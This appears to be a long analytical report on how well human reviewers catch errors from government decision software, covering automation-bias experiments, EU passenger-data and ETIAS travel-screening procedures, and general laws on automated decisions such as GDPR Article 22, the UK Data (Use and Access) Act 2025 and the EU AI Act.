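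In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The report had been nearly finished for months. It appears to have still been unpublished in early December. The Republicans lost those elections, so Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena it from January 2027.

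## Whether human reviewers catch errors when time is short

The Pentagon has not said what the officers who approved the Minab target saw, or how long they looked at it. Researchers have studied a simpler situation, in which people get wrong advice from a computer and can accept or reject it. Trained people mostly keep a correct judgement when the computer contradicts them, even with only seconds to decide. Short deadlines do some harm, but it probably matters more whether reviewers have other evidence and can say no without serious consequences.

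### Seconds to identify an aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with parts of the aircraft obscured and a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. They gave an answer, usually received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct.

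The easier rounds showed enough of the aircraft for participants to work out the answer. When the AI's advice in those rounds was wrong, cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The paper also gives lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, but these include rounds in which the advice was right.

Training may explain the difference, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The public got 52%, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to resist advice. The difference persisted after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

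The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they believed testing was still under way. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is accurate. But a benefits reviewer who hears that a system is "98% accurate" may trust its flags more, even though 69% of the flags in the earlier example are wrong.

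It made little difference whether the advice came from an AI or a person. Two earlier experiments on public-sector decisions had a similar result. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and they were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. They were, however, more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, a pattern researchers call *selective adherence*. A reviewer who behaves this way may reject many flags and look independent, while the mistakes they miss mostly affect one group.

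People can also err by rejecting good advice. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their computer's correct identification of it as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues. They conclude from their experiment that people reject correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice, and put the rejection rate at about 45% in both groups. That is probably a large overestimate, because the number of trials suggests that they counted every easier round with AI advice, including rounds where the participant already had the right answer and had nothing to change.

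### What a time limit changes

Everyone in the aircraft experiment worked under time pressure, so it can't show how time pressure affects accuracy. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In each session, the experts had a time limit for half the images.

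In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, experts abandoned a correct estimate because of the AI's incorrect one in about 7% of cases. The time limit did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. With 28 people judging ten images in each condition, there were at most about 20 such cases per condition, too few to rule out a moderate effect on frequency. Some earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that people rely more on automation under time pressure, while others found that they rely on it less.

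The errors seem to have grown because rushed experts moved further towards the AI's estimate. A common measure of this movement divides the change in someone's estimate by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. If a pathologist first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the result is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.5, which means the two estimates counted equally. In the experiment, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate, and its influence was greater under the time limit. More experienced experts relied on it less.

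The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall and offset some of the harm from the time limit, so taking the software away from rushed reviewers could easily make them less accurate. But a government reviewer of flags often has to choose between two actions, such as stopping a payment or continuing it, with no option in between.

### Child-welfare staff who saw the wrong scores

The most encouraging evidence comes from officials doing their ordinary work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, they began to see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the children were to need serious intervention. If a child's predicted risk of being removed from home scored 18 or higher, the software labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

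A fault then fed wrong data into some of the calculations, often by returning a zero where a family had a record. The errors were accidental, and the staff did not know about them. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions, using data on 11,802 reports.

Staff investigated 66% of the cases with a mandatory label, but only 57% of those that had the label by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range, so the hotline staff had apparently picked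 out families who needed help.

These results are impressive but weakest for false positives. More than half of the mistaken mandatory labels still led to an investigation, and below the top range of scores, staff did not clearly correct scores that were too high. Staff may also not have noticed that any scores were wrong. A worker who hears an alarming call may decide to investigate whatever score the screen displays, which protects the child equally well but requires no judgement about the software.

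De-Arteaga and colleagues give several likely reasons for the staff's success. The staff had heard the call, could open the full administrative records and had time to read them. They had also learned the job before the score existed. New employees who have always had a score may not do as well.

### Judges and court papers

Judges have more independence than hotline staff, but it is unclear how much their review improves on an algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, reports that the first randomised trial of giving judges a risk score found no effect. The judges followed the score's recommendations 70% of the time, though they would presumably have reached many of the same decisions anyway. More recent studies found that judges often override recommendations, and one found that some judges outperform them. If only some judges do better than the algorithm,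 letting all judges override it will add errors in some courtrooms and remove them in others.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examines a task much like reviewing Michigan's unanswered questionnaires. A court can enter a default judgment when a person sued over a debt does not respond, which leaves nobody to point out mistakes in the creditor's papers. Reviewers checked the papers against seven legal requirements. Unaided reviewers were right 78% of the time about whether the creditor had sued before the deadline, compared with 87% for reviewers with AI help and 88% for the AI alone.

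AI assistance made people more accurate on all seven requirements, but on six of them the AI alone was slightly more accurate than the people it assisted. People also had a small tendency to accept its wrong recommendations. The AI is still a large improvement for a court that would otherwise sign these judgments after a glance.

This evidence does not establish a single rate of automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The experiments also lasted minutes or hours, whereas a reviewer in a benefits office may handle the same kind of flag every day for years.

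### Why errors get through

ICE approved lists of students in bulk at 1.2 seconds per name, which is too fast for anyone to check anything. With a little more time, people can check but may stop trying to. Participants interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people supervise AI agents, said that under time pressure they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced its output. They were more careful when the stakes were high. One said of important tasks, "I will not directly use the output the AI gives me". Government reviewers may not know when to take more care, because a flag that could cost a family its rent money looks much like the other 49 in the day's queue.

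Extra time does little to help a reviewer who has only the data behind the flag, such as Michigan's averaged wages. Allegheny's staff also had information from the telephone call, which was not part of the score. Similarly, reviewers at a benefits agency might call the employer, and those in a targeting cell might check a recent photograph.

Rare errors are also hard to catch. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) told its participants that organisations only use systems that are very good at their task, which makes the remaining errors difficult to detect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. ICE's identity matches were wrong for about one name in 280, so a reviewer checking 50 names a day would see a false match roughly once a week.

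Disagreeing with the system usually takes longer than agreeing with it. Suppose a reviewer must clear 50 flags in an eight-hour day, and it takes three minutes to confirm a flag but 20 to reject one, because a rejection needs evidence. The reviewer can reject at most 19 flags. At 31% precision, about 34 of the 50 are wrong, so even a reviewer who recognized every false flag would have to confirm about 15 of them to meet the quota. The quota would be mainly at fault for those errors. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that productivity targets and pressure from superiors can make it rational for officials to rely on software.

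Disagreeing with the score can also be risky for the reviewer. A hotline worker who closes a "mandatory" case has to persuade a supervisor, and will have to explain the decision again if the child is later hurt, while a worker who opens an unnecessary investigation can say that the score required it. Allegheny may have good reasons for making high-risk cases harder to close, but the same rule in a fraud unit would make false accusations harder to dismiss.

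Some reviewers can see an error but have no authority to stop the action that follows. The manager of Michigan's collections unit could not halt a collection, no matter how convincing the caller was. An objection protects people only if it suspends the action until someone with the power to decide has resolved it.

### What a human-oversight rule can hide

Governments often answer worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies legitimise flawed systems because an agency with a reviewer appears to have dealt with the risk of error. HMRC's staff, for example, formally made every decision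 to suspend Child Benefit, though usually on little more than a travel match. When something goes wrong, the agency and its vendor can blame the reviewer.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains how a human operator with limited control can wrongly take the blame for an accident. Elish named the idea after the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

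One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The operators misread the situation and switched off emergency pumps that would have helped. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank that stayed full. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe that set off the accident, but chose to keep the reactor running. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to explanations that blame only them. The article makes a similar argument about the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people.

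Elish's pattern fits accidents with an obvious operator better than it fits most administrative errors. In Michigan the state paid, and in Britain the head of HMRC apologised to Parliament. The Baltimore County principal, who missed an easily overlooked cancellation, comes closest to a moral crumple zone. When thousands of people lose money or status through a data match, it seems more common for no individual to be held accountable.

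Green's claim that people cannot perform oversight is too strong as a general rule. In Allegheny County, staff kept a software fault from deciding many cases when no automatic safeguard did. If the county had removed these reviewers because studies of other reviewers were discouraging, families with wrongly calculated scores would have been worse off.

Even so, the Allegheny study supports Green's main proposal, which is that agencies should justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get public approval for both before they begin. Since review works in some offices and fails in others, an agency should have to test its own, and test it again if, like HMRC, it changes the process after the pilot.

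### Improving the review, and the time it takes

Simply explaining the software's reasoning to reviewers may not help them catch errors. A 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that the most effective designs get people to question an output and verify it independently, whereas explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Spatola cites research suggesting that explanations help when checking them is easier than doing the task unaided, and when users have a reason to check.

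People are also less likely to rely uncritically on automation when they expect to answer for their decisions, according to earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite. This is a practical reason to put a named officer in charge, as long as that officer has the time and evidence to do the job and isn't just there to take the blame.

Other safeguards take up staff time. The table estimates how much for the benefits agency in the earlier example, where 20 reviewers each handle 50 flags a day. The estimates are based on assumed times because few trials have measured how long the safeguards take when officials are working to a quota.

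| Safeguard | Extra time per reviewer per day |
|---|---|
| One test case that the agency knows to be wrong | About 10 minutes |
| A 30-second wait before confirming or rejecting each flag | 25 minutes |
| A two-minute written reason for each decision | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| A second full review of every flag | 8 hours, or 20 more reviewers |

A forced wait is easy to impose, but probably does little unless the reviewer can use it to look something up. In the pathology experiment, experts without a time limit made smaller errors than those with one, but gave up correct answers about as often. A wait would be more useful against bulk approval. With a 30-second wait per name, ICE's division chief would have needed more than six hours for the 735 students and might have asked for help.

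An agency can also make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's. This may take no extra time if they already examine every file properly, but it removes any time saved by letting them skim. Participants in the aircraft and pathology experiments gave their own answers first, and wrong advice still led some of them to change their answers. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so they didn't measure how much answering first helped.

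A second reviewer can catch many more errors if the two work independently. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of false flags. One reviewer would let through about 5,900 of the 19,800 false flags in the example, and two would let through about 1,800. Sending the second reviewer only the flags that the first has confirmed would cut the extra work roughly in half. But if both look at the same faulty wage record, the second will tend to miss the same errors as the first, so a law that requires two people to confirm a match can double the agency's costs while catching few additional errors.

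Test cases are the cheapest item in the table, and they also let the agency measure how often reviewers catch errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including known-wrong cases in reviewers' training. An agency could also mix them into the daily queue, provided it removes them before anyone stops a real payment. One case per reviewer per day would produce 400 results in 20 working days, enough to estimate the office's overall catch rate to within about five percentage points. Each reviewer would see only 20, too few to rank individuals fairly. The tests would also give reviewers regular practice at finding errors that are otherwise rare.

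Courts and auditors can later examine a reviewer's written reasons, but requiring reasons only when a reviewer rejects a flag can discourage disagreement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also advises that overriding the system should not harm the careers of reviewers who are judged on how many cases they clear. In a fraud unit where most flags are wrong, it would make more sense to require reasons from whoever wants to stop the payment.

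## European travel screening, where law sets who reviews a match and by when

Two European Union laws specify who must check a computer match on a traveller before anyone acts on it. The Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive covers the booking data of people who fly into or out of the EU. The other sets up the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), an online permit for visitors who don't need a visa. ETIAS has the stricter rules. Officials have a deadline set in hours, the file records which officer assessed the case, and the software will not produce a refusal notice until someone enters the reasons. But ETIAS has not started operating, so nobody yet knows whether officials can follow these rules.

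### Booking data and the police

An airline's booking record includes the passenger's name, itinerary, contact details, payment method and baggage. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016), airlines send these records to a Passenger Information Unit in each country. The unit's software compares them with databases of wanted people and objects, and with criteria the unit has set in advance to identify suspicious travel. The unit may make these comparisons only to fight terrorism or serious crime.

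Staff must then review every match individually "by non-automated means" before the unit passes it to the police or another authority. According to the European Commission (2020), which reviewed the directive's first years, this ensures that nobody faces even an extra airport check without human intervention. The Commission found that every member state had put the requirement into national law.

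The directive requires units to assess passengers before they are due to arrive or depart, but its rule on reviewing matches sets no separate time limit. Belgium gives its unit 24 hours to validate a match, after which the police or intelligence service concerned must act without delay. If a match comes up as a two-hour flight takes off, a reviewer who uses the full 24 hours will finish long after the passenger has left the airport. In practice, the unit therefore has to review many matches before the flight lands, however busy it is.

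### What the Court of Justice required

The Court of Justice of the European Union set the main limits on this screening in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). The Ligue, a Belgian human rights group, had sued in 2017 to annul the Belgian law that applied the directive. Belgium's government replied that the data were an essential tool against terrorism and serious crime. The Court upheld the directive but read it narrowly, because software assesses everyone who flies, whether or not there is reason to suspect them.

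Units may not use a self-learning system that can change its criteria, or the weight of each one, without human intervention or review. The directive calls for criteria set in advance, and the Court added that if nobody can tell why a program produced a match, staff can't review it properly and the passenger can't challenge it. A model that engineers train on past cases and then freeze may fall outside the Court's wording, because it no longer changes itself. But staff and passengers would face the same problem if nobody could explain its matches.

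The criteria must also take account of facts that point to innocence as well as guilt. They may not put an ethnic or religious group at a particular disadvantage, even if they are neutrally worded. Units must revise the criteria based on experience to reduce false positives.

The Court also set specific requirements for the human review. Member states must give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria, so that staff in the same unit treat similar matches alike. A unit may pass on a match only if the review leaves a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime. If the software and the reviewer disagree, the police must prefer the reviewer's conclusion. The unit must document both the review and the automated processing, so that others can later check whether they were lawful. ICE's review of student records would have failed most of these requirements, since its initiative was not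 written down.

A passenger who wants to challenge a decision must be able to understand how the criteria work, although officials need not reveal the criteria at that stage. If the case goes to court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at risk.

Police sometimes ask a unit to search its stored records later. The Court generally requires a court or an independent authority to approve such a search beforehand, but in an urgent case the review can follow within a short time, much as in the *Khalsa* ruling on Indian bank accounts. The European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) adds that an officer inside the investigating authority is not independent enough to give the approval.

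Governments have been slow to apply the ruling. In March 2025, almost three years after it, the Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, found "a substantial lack of implementation efforts". Some countries had started adapting their laws, so a passenger's protection presumably depended on where the plane landed. The Commission's earlier review had also found gaps in the rules on keeping records of each search. Three countries had failed to require all the necessary information, and three had failed to give their supervisory authority proper access to the records, which makes the records less useful for accountability.

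### How many matches survive review

The Court cited Commission figures showing that human reviewers found the match wrong for at least five of every six people identified in 2018 and 2019. Without that review, units would have sent these wrong matches to the police. The Court accepted that so many false positives made the system less suitable for its purpose, but not unsuitable, because it had already identified some passengers who posed a risk.

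These figures are also fairly good evidence that the reviewers do reject matches. An office that approved nearly everything would have reported much higher precision. Many of the mistakes may have been easy to spot, though, such as matching a passenger who shared a name with a wanted person but had a different date of birth. The figures also can't include mistakes that the reviewers missed. Units often could not learn of those because police in some countries, the Commission found, gave little feedback on the matches the units passed on. The police cited confidentiality, data protection and open investigations.

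Germany has published more detail. *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025*, a set of parliamentary questions from the Bundestag, repeats government figures for 2024. Heise's *BKA* reports what happened after the matches.

| Germany, 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Booking records processed | 548 million |
| Passengers | About 153 million |
| Matches with police databases | 207,409 |
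| Matches passed on after review | About 90,000 |
| Arrests | 1,525 |

German reviewers passed on about 43% of the database matches, compared with 17% for the EU. The two figures are hard to compare because the EU figure also includes matches with the units' own criteria, which are probably less reliable than a wanted list. Most of the matches that German reviewers passed on also seem to come from searches for objects, presumably including lost and stolen passports. German authorities received 67,059 records because of these searches, and the government has not evaluated the outcomes.

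If those are part of the 90,000, about 23,000 matches with wanted people remain. Besides the arrests, heise lists 3,908 cases of open surveillance, 2,363 of covert observation, 2,233 attempts to establish where somebody lived and 397 refusals of entry. Together with the arrests, that is about 10,400 cases, fewer than half of the 23,000. The system led to about one arrest for every 100,000 passengers screened. This low rate is not in itself a failure, since very few passengers are wanted by the police.

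Neither source gives the time spent on each review, but the staffing figures allow a rough upper estimate. The Federal Criminal Police Office had 93 posts for this work. If everyone in those posts only reviewed database matches, each person would handle about ten per working day and could spend roughly 47 minutes on each match. The real figure must be lower because the staff have other duties. But even a tenth of 47 minutes would be enough to compare two identities carefully, and it is about 235 times as long as ICE's division chief had for each student.

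### One application through ETIAS

ETIAS appears still not to be operating in early December 2026, so there are no figures yet on how many applications it will flag, how often the flags will be right or how long reviews will take. In December 2025 eu-LISA, the EU agency responsible for the computer system, was preparing to launch it by the end of 2026. The EU postponed the launch indefinitely in August 2026, according to Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026). *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely* (Corry, 2026) attributes the delay to technical failures in the Entry/Exit System, a new database of border crossings that ETIAS is supposed to search. In mid-October the EU had no launch date and the application site was not open. Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*, called a launch in 2026 unlikely.

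The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018) sets out the procedure. When a teacher in Brazil applies for permission to take a holiday in Portugal, software compares the application with EU, Europol and Interpol databases, a watchlist, and indicators of security, migration and health risks. If nothing matches, the software issues the authorisation automatically, normally within minutes. Only an official can refuse one. This is similar to the difference between fast grants and fast cut-offs in benefit systems, although a mistaken travel authorisation could let in someone dangerous.

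The teacher's application matches two records. A Spanish record wrongly lists her as having overstayed, because nobody registered her departure, just as British travel records missed families who came home by ferry. An older Italian record shows that border guards refused her entry.

The ETIAS Central Unit, at the EU border agency Frontex, has 12 hours to check whether the records are about her. If they were about somebody else, it would delete the false matches and the software would issue the authorisation. They are about her, so the file goes to a national unit by 9 p.m. on Monday. The Central Unit's check, like ICE's identity check, does not establish whether the records justify any action.

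The European Parliament and Council set priority rules for which country handles the case. Generally, it is the country that supplied the data that triggered the manual review. If several countries did, certain serious alerts take priority, followed by the most recent data. Spain is therefore responsible for the teacher's application, although she is going to Portugal. Portugal would have handled it only if no member state's data had triggered the review.

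Spain then has to hear from Italy, which has 60 hours to give a reasoned opinion. If Italy uses all 60, it answers at 9 a.m. on Thursday. Spain must decide, or ask the teacher for more information, by 9 a.m. on Friday, 96 hours after she applied. The Spanish unit would therefore have 24 hours to consider all the opinions together.

The limits can extend if the unit needs more evidence:

| Step | Who must act | Time limit | If they do not |
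|---|---|---|---|
| Check of identity | Central Unit | 12 hours | No default outcome |
| Opinion | Other countries concerned, or Europol | 60 hours | Counts as a positive opinion |
| Decision or request for documents | Responsible national unit | 96 hours from the application | No default outcome |
| Sending documents | Applicant | 10 days from receiving the request | Refusal |
| Decision on the documents | Responsible national unit | 96 hours from receiving them | No default outcome |
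| Interview, in exceptional cases | Applicant and national unit or consulate | 10 days from the invitation | Refusal if the applicant fails to attend |
| Decision after an interview | Responsible national unit | 48 hours | No default outcome |

If Spain asks the teacher for her old boarding pass, the case can take up to 18 days. If it also interviews her, the case can take about 29 days. The unit must send the interview invitation within 72 hours of getting the documents. She can avoid most of the harm from the delay by applying well before the trip. The wait comes before she has the authorisation, so unlike a family whose Child Benefit has stopped, she isn't losing something she already relied on.

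The officer who assesses the risk must record the result and its justification, whether the unit grants or refuses the application. The system also records the officer's identity, the data used, and the date and time of each operation. A court looking into a refusal would therefore know whom to ask, which Judge Reyes did not know at first in the ICE case.

### What a reviewer can overrule

The rules on responsibility partly address the concern that reviewers may lack the information to overturn a match. A Spanish official can probably get a Spanish border record corrected more easily than a Portuguese official could. The unit can get evidence from outside the database by asking the teacher for documents. Later amendments, which EU Monitor reproduces, also give the Central Unit temporary access to the results of each search.

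A reviewer who has the relevant information may still lack the power to act on it. If Italy gives a negative opinion, Spain has to refuse the application, even if the boarding pass has cleared up the Spanish record and the Spanish officer thinks Italy is wrong. If the negative opinion comes from Europol, Spain could still grant the application and record why.

The national unit also has no discretion over two kinds of match. It must refuse anyone whose passport is listed as lost, stolen or invalid in the Schengen Information System, the EU's shared police and border database, and anyone a country has listed there for refusal of entry. The reviewer can check whether the alert is about the applicant, but not whether it was justified. There is a case for this, since a national unit should not casually ignore another authority's formal decision. But if the alert is out of date, the human review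 only confirms the error, as happened with the target record for the Minab school.

When a traveller matches one of ETIAS's risk indicators, however, the unit may never decide automatically and must assess the person individually. This is sensible, because an indicator describes a group of travellers, and most people in the group have probably done nothing wrong.

Reviewers of airline bookings have less information. The Court noted that the software analyses unverified data, and reviewers usually can't ask the passenger for an explanation because a question before the flight could warn a fugitive not to board. The requirement of reasonable suspicion helps, but an officer who meets the passenger at the gate will often be the first person able to hear their explanation.

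### Appealing from another continent

If Spain refuses the teacher, she gets an email with the name and address of the Spanish unit, the legal ground, how to appeal, and the deadline. The form, set out in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/102* (2022), also lists any country that gave a negative opinion. It has a compulsory field for the facts and reasoning, and the EU pays to translate that text. This is far better notice than Michigan gave people it accused of fraud. But an official could enter the same stock sentence in the compulsory field every time, and the software would accept it.

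Appealing is harder, because the European Parliament and Council left appeals to the country that made the decision, under that country's law. The teacher would have to challenge the refusal in Spain, and the Commission's form provides for a separate appeal against the negative opinion, in her case in Italy. The national unit must send her information about appeals in an official language of her country, but it doesn't have to find her a lawyer or pay for one. Few people are likely to pursue two cases abroad for the sake of a holiday. People with family or work in Europe have more reason to appeal, and probably more to lose while they wait.

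She could apply again instead, for €20. The earlier refusal can't automatically lead to a second one, but it would itself produce a match, so officials would have to process the new application manually too. Unless Italy has changed its position, Spain would have to refuse again. In some cases, such as on humanitarian grounds, a country can issue an authorisation valid only for its own territory, which might help somebody visiting a dying parent.

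A passenger stopped because of a booking record may not know that a match was the reason. The directive gives passengers the right to go to court and receive compensation for damage, but someone under covert observation doesn't know there is anything to challenge. The European Data Protection Board recommends clear rules on what authorities must disclose and when they may withhold it. Until countries adopt such rules, checks by data protection officers and supervisory authorities probably protect most passengers more than the right to sue does.

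### Which way a deadline pushes

Officials short of time might approve doubtful applications or refuse them, and the regulation contains incentives for both. Countries and Europol lose their say if they miss the 60-hour deadline, which favours the applicant but could let an understaffed office admit someone it had good reason to stop. An applicant who doesn't respond is refused. Michigan treated silence similarly, but the ten days in ETIAS run from receipt instead of mailing, and the teacher would lose only a trip and a fee.

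Refusing takes the responsible unit more work than granting, because a refusal needs the extra statement of facts. But an officer may fear being blamed for admitting someone who later commits an attack, and is unlikely to be blamed for turning away a tourist. Allegheny County's hotline workers faced similar pressure to investigate. An officer with an hour left can also ask for documents, which meets the first deadline and starts another 96 hours once they arrive. The regulation allows such a request only when the information is insufficient, but a busy officer can easily come to judge it insufficient. The system is not yet running, so this is a guess, but the deadline seems more likely to cause unnecessary requests than hasty refusals.

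Auditors will be able to test this once ETIAS opens, because the files will record when each operation took place. If requests for documents cluster in the last few hours before the deadline, or if applicants' replies rarely change the decision, the units probably need more staff.

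## General laws on automated government decisions

ETIAS and the passenger records law each set rules for one kind of screening. Benefit checks and police cameras usually have no specific law, so they fall under a general law on personal data or artificial intelligence, if any applies. These general laws differ mainly in whether they protect people before or after an agency acts. Some require the agency to get permission, test its software or have a person decide first. Others let the agency act immediately and give the affected person a right to complain, which is less useful to someone who has already lost money they needed for rent.

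| Rule | Who must act | Before the action | After the action | Does it reach a system that only recommends? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | The body using the personal data | It needs a contract, consent or a law that allows automation | Human review on request | Yes, if others rely on it heavily |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The body using the personal data | It needs special grounds only for sensitive data | Information, a chance to reply, human review | Only if no person is meaningfully involved |
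| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The supplier and the agency using the system | Rights assessment, trained overseer | Explanation on request | Mostly yes |
| Canada's directive | The federal department | Published assessment, and a human decision when the impact is high | A way to challenge the decision | Yes |
| US guidance on high-impact AI | The federal agency | Testing and an impact assessment | Human review and appeal where appropriate | Yes, if its output is a principal basis for the decision |

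### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Governments mostly rely on legal authorisation, so a legislature has to approve the automation first. A separate directive with a similar rule covers police work on crime.

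Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person reply, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Article 22 doesn't require any of this to happen before the decision takes effect.

Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025) argue in *The Inscrutable Code?* that when a rule covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, minimal human involvement can take a decision outside it, even if the human had no realistic chance of changing the outcome. They prefer a definition that includes software that only summarises the options or recommends one.

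Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into groups that determined what help they could get. The software classified single mothers as the least employable, according to *Automated Decision-Making in Government and the Risk to Democratic Norms* (Recanati, 2024). Clerks could change the result, but the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon reported that they did so in fewer than 1% of cases. On a literal reading of "solely", the clerks' involvement would have been enough to keep the system outside Article 22. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018 on constitutional grounds, and the government said it would drop the system.

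The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in *SCHUFA Holding* in December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender then refused the loan. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender would be unable to.

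The same reasoning should apply when one government office calculates a fraud score and another acts on it. The Court did not say how often the second office must follow the score for the ruling to apply, though the German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Allegheny County's staff investigated only about two thirds of the cases that their software labelled for mandatory investigation, so a European office that followed its software about as often might fall outside the ruling. An agency that wants to stay outside the ruling has a reason to record how often its staff disagree with the software.

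National data protection authorities enforce the regulation, and people can also sue. Fines can reach €20 million, or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover if that is more, but each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined. In 2021 the Dutch regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for misusing nationality data in childcare benefits, where Recanati counts more than 20,000 families wrongly accused of fraud. In 2022 it fined the tax authority another €3.7 million for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Both fines were for processing data unlawfully, not for breaching Article 22, and both came years after the families had lost their money.

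### Britain's shift to safeguards afterwards

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect in February 2026. An agency no longer needs consent, a contract or specific legislation to fully automate a significant decision. It still needs the legal power to make the decision and a lawful basis for using the data. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, restrictions like the old ones still apply.

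In return, the agency must tell people about significant automated decisions it has taken about them, let them reply and contest the decision, and provide human intervention if they ask. This Act does not require the agency to do any of this before it acts, so it could stop a payment overnight and explain why the next morning. The ordinary British law of fair procedure may still require advance notice in a particular case.

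A reasonable argument for the change is that requiring a person in every case encourages agencies to hire somebody to click "approve". Reviewing a few disputed cases properly may protect people better, and most people are happy for software to grant a routine application. But review on request only helps those who ask for it, and in Michigan people appealed only about 7% of the fraud findings.

The Act improves on the word "solely" by counting a decision as automated if there is no meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging that must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. HMRC's suspensions of Child Benefit, which staff made on little more than a travel match, might therefore count as automated. However, ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, and the rules still don't cover a system that recommends an action to a reviewer who really considers it.

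The Information Commissioner can impose large fines, but the new rules are less than a year old and have hardly any enforcement record. Finding the systems is difficult too. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards cite a register of at least 55 automated systems in British government and argue that neither Parliament nor the courts are well equipped to scrutinise them. They want a compulsory impact assessment before an agency builds or buys a system, and audits that a court could use when someone challenges a decision. The 2025 Act introduced neither. Existing law already requires an assessment of high-risk data processing, but the agency can keep the assessment private.

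### The AI Act's two reviewers, and the delay

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates the system as well as the decision. It lists high-risk uses, which include helping to decide who gets or loses public benefits and many uses by police and migration officials. The supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that a person can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The agency using the system must assign someone with the training and authority to oversee it, and must assess its effect on people's rights before first using it.

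These duties cover software that only assists a decision. They exclude some narrow or preparatory tasks, unless the software profiles people.

The strictest duty applies to remote biometric identification, such as a camera that compares the faces in a station with a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have each verified it separately. One of them can be the person operating the system, and a log entry may be enough proof of each check. This rule puts the check before the action, but two people who look at the same blurred photograph may well make the same mistake.

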